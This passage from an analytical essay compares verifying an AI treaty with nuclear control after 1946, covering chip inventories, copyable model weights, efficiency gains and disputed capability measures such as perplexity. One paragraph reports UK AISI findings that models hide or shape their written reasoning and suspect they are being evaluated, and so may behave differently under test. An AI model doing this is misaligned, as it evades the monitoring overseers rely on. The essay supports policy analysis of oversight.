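Scher and Thiergart concluded that verifying many AI agreements was "likely feasible", even if governments needed them very soon. They also said that the vast majority of their mechanisms would take years of research, and that checking for secret training runs looked difficult overall. Physical access connects these statements, because inspectors can check a chip on site when there is not yet a technical way to prove what it is doing.

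Their answer is more positive than the double negative of September 1946, and it includes methods. But it carries less weight as an agreement because it is the view of two researchers, whereas the advisers of twelve governments, including the main rivals, signed the 1946 report. Using access in place of missing technology also creates political difficulties, as Committee 2's demand for foreign managers showed.

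### From uranium to chips

Advanced chips resemble uranium in that large AI projects need them and few places supply them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because they are never a by-product of making something else, whereas the 1946 scientists worried about uranium from vanadium mills and old mine tailings.

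Chips also have ordinary uses on a very large scale. Zaidi and Dafoe note that governments could control the nuclear supply chain with relatively little disruption to industry, and that AI was already a major economic technology when they wrote. Companies have bought millions of chips that no inspector counted, so a first inventory would have gaps, as an inventory of Soviet and American plutonium would have had by the 1950s. These gaps would matter less over time than gaps in a plutonium inventory, because hidden chips gradually fail and fall behind newer ones, while plutonium stays usable for thousands of years.

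Hidden fuel plants and hidden data centres are harder to compare. The biggest data centres, like the fuel plants of 1945, are huge and use a great deal of electricity. But Scher and Thiergart preferred tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. They thought inspectors might have to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips. With cooling, 5,000 H100s use around 7 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized factory. The 1946 scientists had warned that someone might split a fuel plant into smaller units, and splitting a data centre this way is becoming an ordinary engineering option.

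A finished AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Guarding it is in some ways like guarding finished nuclear fuel. Inspectors would struggle to find a stolen copy, just as they would struggle to find a secret bomb workshop. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a secure data centre and monitoring the centre closely.

The parallel fails because model weights can be copied. Stealing 10 kilograms of plutonium leaves a plant 10 kilograms short, but copying weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive, and the thief can make as many copies as they like. Running the model still requires chips, but far fewer than training it did. A developer can also publish the weights. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes two experts who say that releasing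 such a general capability to the public has no comparable analogue in nuclear weapons.

The risk of seizure carries over better to AI, since a government could expel the inspectors and take over the data centres on its territory. In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario where countries delay superintelligence until 2040. It includes something like Committee 2's idea of wrecking the plants first, which they call "mutually assured compute destruction". This might deter a seizure, but a government that fears a surprise attack would have a reason to hide some chips.

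More efficient training is the closest match to the gas centrifuge, since it lets a developer reach the same ability with fewer chips. If researchers halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, the 1 per cent of chip-hours that inspectors cannot explain in three years could train as capable a model as 8 per cent could today. A member of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, said that gains in compute efficiency seem to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

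Chips may be the harder case. Anyone who wanted centrifuges still had to build thousands of precise machines from parts that governments could try to keep off the market. A better training method is only an idea, and it makes every chip that someone already owns more useful for training. A bomb also needs at least some kilograms of fuel, however clever the design. Nobody knows whether dangerous AI has a comparable minimum, or how low it would be.

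### What the limit would measure

Uranium had an agreed unit of measurement in 1946, but AI developers still disagree about which unit to use for AI. Laws on advanced AI had mostly relied on the amount of compute used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that this approach might be failing because companies were getting better results from models that spend longer reasoning about each answer.

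OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed a different measure, perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. He wanted developers to use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. If it typically gives the correct piece a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely options. A lower perplexity means the model predicts better.

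A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the measure in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The September report similarly never defined "effective".

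Perplexity scores depend on how a developer cuts text into pieces, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Suppose a model gives a passage a probability of 1 in 4,096. Cutting the passage into four pieces gives an average probability of 1 in 8 per piece and a perplexity of 8. Cutting it into three longer pieces gives an average of 1 in 16 and a perplexity of 16, though the model is no worse at predicting the passage. Inspectors could fix this by scoring each character instead, but they would still have to agree on the test passages and keep them out of everyone's training data.

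A more serious problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Epoch AI found a similar timing across the industry in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and the acceleration roughly coincided with companies' turn to reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. OpenAI's scores have improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so perplexity does capture some of what matters.

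Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that relying on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Similarly, a nuclear limit that covered only diffusion plants would have encouraged governments to work on centrifuges.

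Both companies published numbers they had measured themselves, and trade secrets make those numbers hard for outsiders to check. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The 1946 scientists had the opposite problem, because they had public sources but could not see inside the plants. The public has to trust METR's evaluators, who saw the evidence, and that may be the best any AI treaty could achieve.

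Even with full access, the inspectors might not understand what they saw. On 2 December, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. It also found that they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. One pre-release Anthropic model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently, a problem inspectors don't face when they weigh uranium. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that some of the properties that help monitors are weakening faster than they expected.

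### Is politics the main obstacle?

Scher and Thiergart's work supports the view that what is mainly missing is political will. Governments can send people to count chips without a perfect science of AI, and money and a few years of engineering could supply much of the technology they lack. If they wait for better tools, companies will go on installing chips that nobody has counted. On this view, AI is roughly where atomic energy was in September 1946, with no known scientific barrier to control and a hard negotiation ahead.

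The other reading is that AI hasn't got that far. The September report was hedged, but scientists from rival countries had agreed on what the dangerous material was and how it moved from mine to weapon. The equivalent for AI would be an agreed account of how chips, training methods and later improvements produce a dangerous ability, but the leading companies cannot yet agree on how to measure that ability. Technical standards are at an early stage too. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the British institute described its work with developers as best practice that could later inform formal standards.

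Each reading is right about a different kind of limit. The 1946 answer probably carries over to a treaty that restricts how many chips a country may gather in one place, or how large a training run may be: there are real technical problems, but no known scientific fact rules out a useful degree of control. The second reading is stronger for a treaty that restricts what models can do, because nobody can reliably measure that, and inspectors are losing some of the methods they have.

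A government could start with the chips, even though they are only a rough guide to danger. The 1946 scientists also reached their finding without an exact threshold. But a limit on chips would need regular tightening as training became more efficient, while OpenAI's proposed limits would loosen as safeguards improved. Someone would have to decide when to change either kind of limit, and the two sides in 1946 could not agree on who should make that kind of decision.
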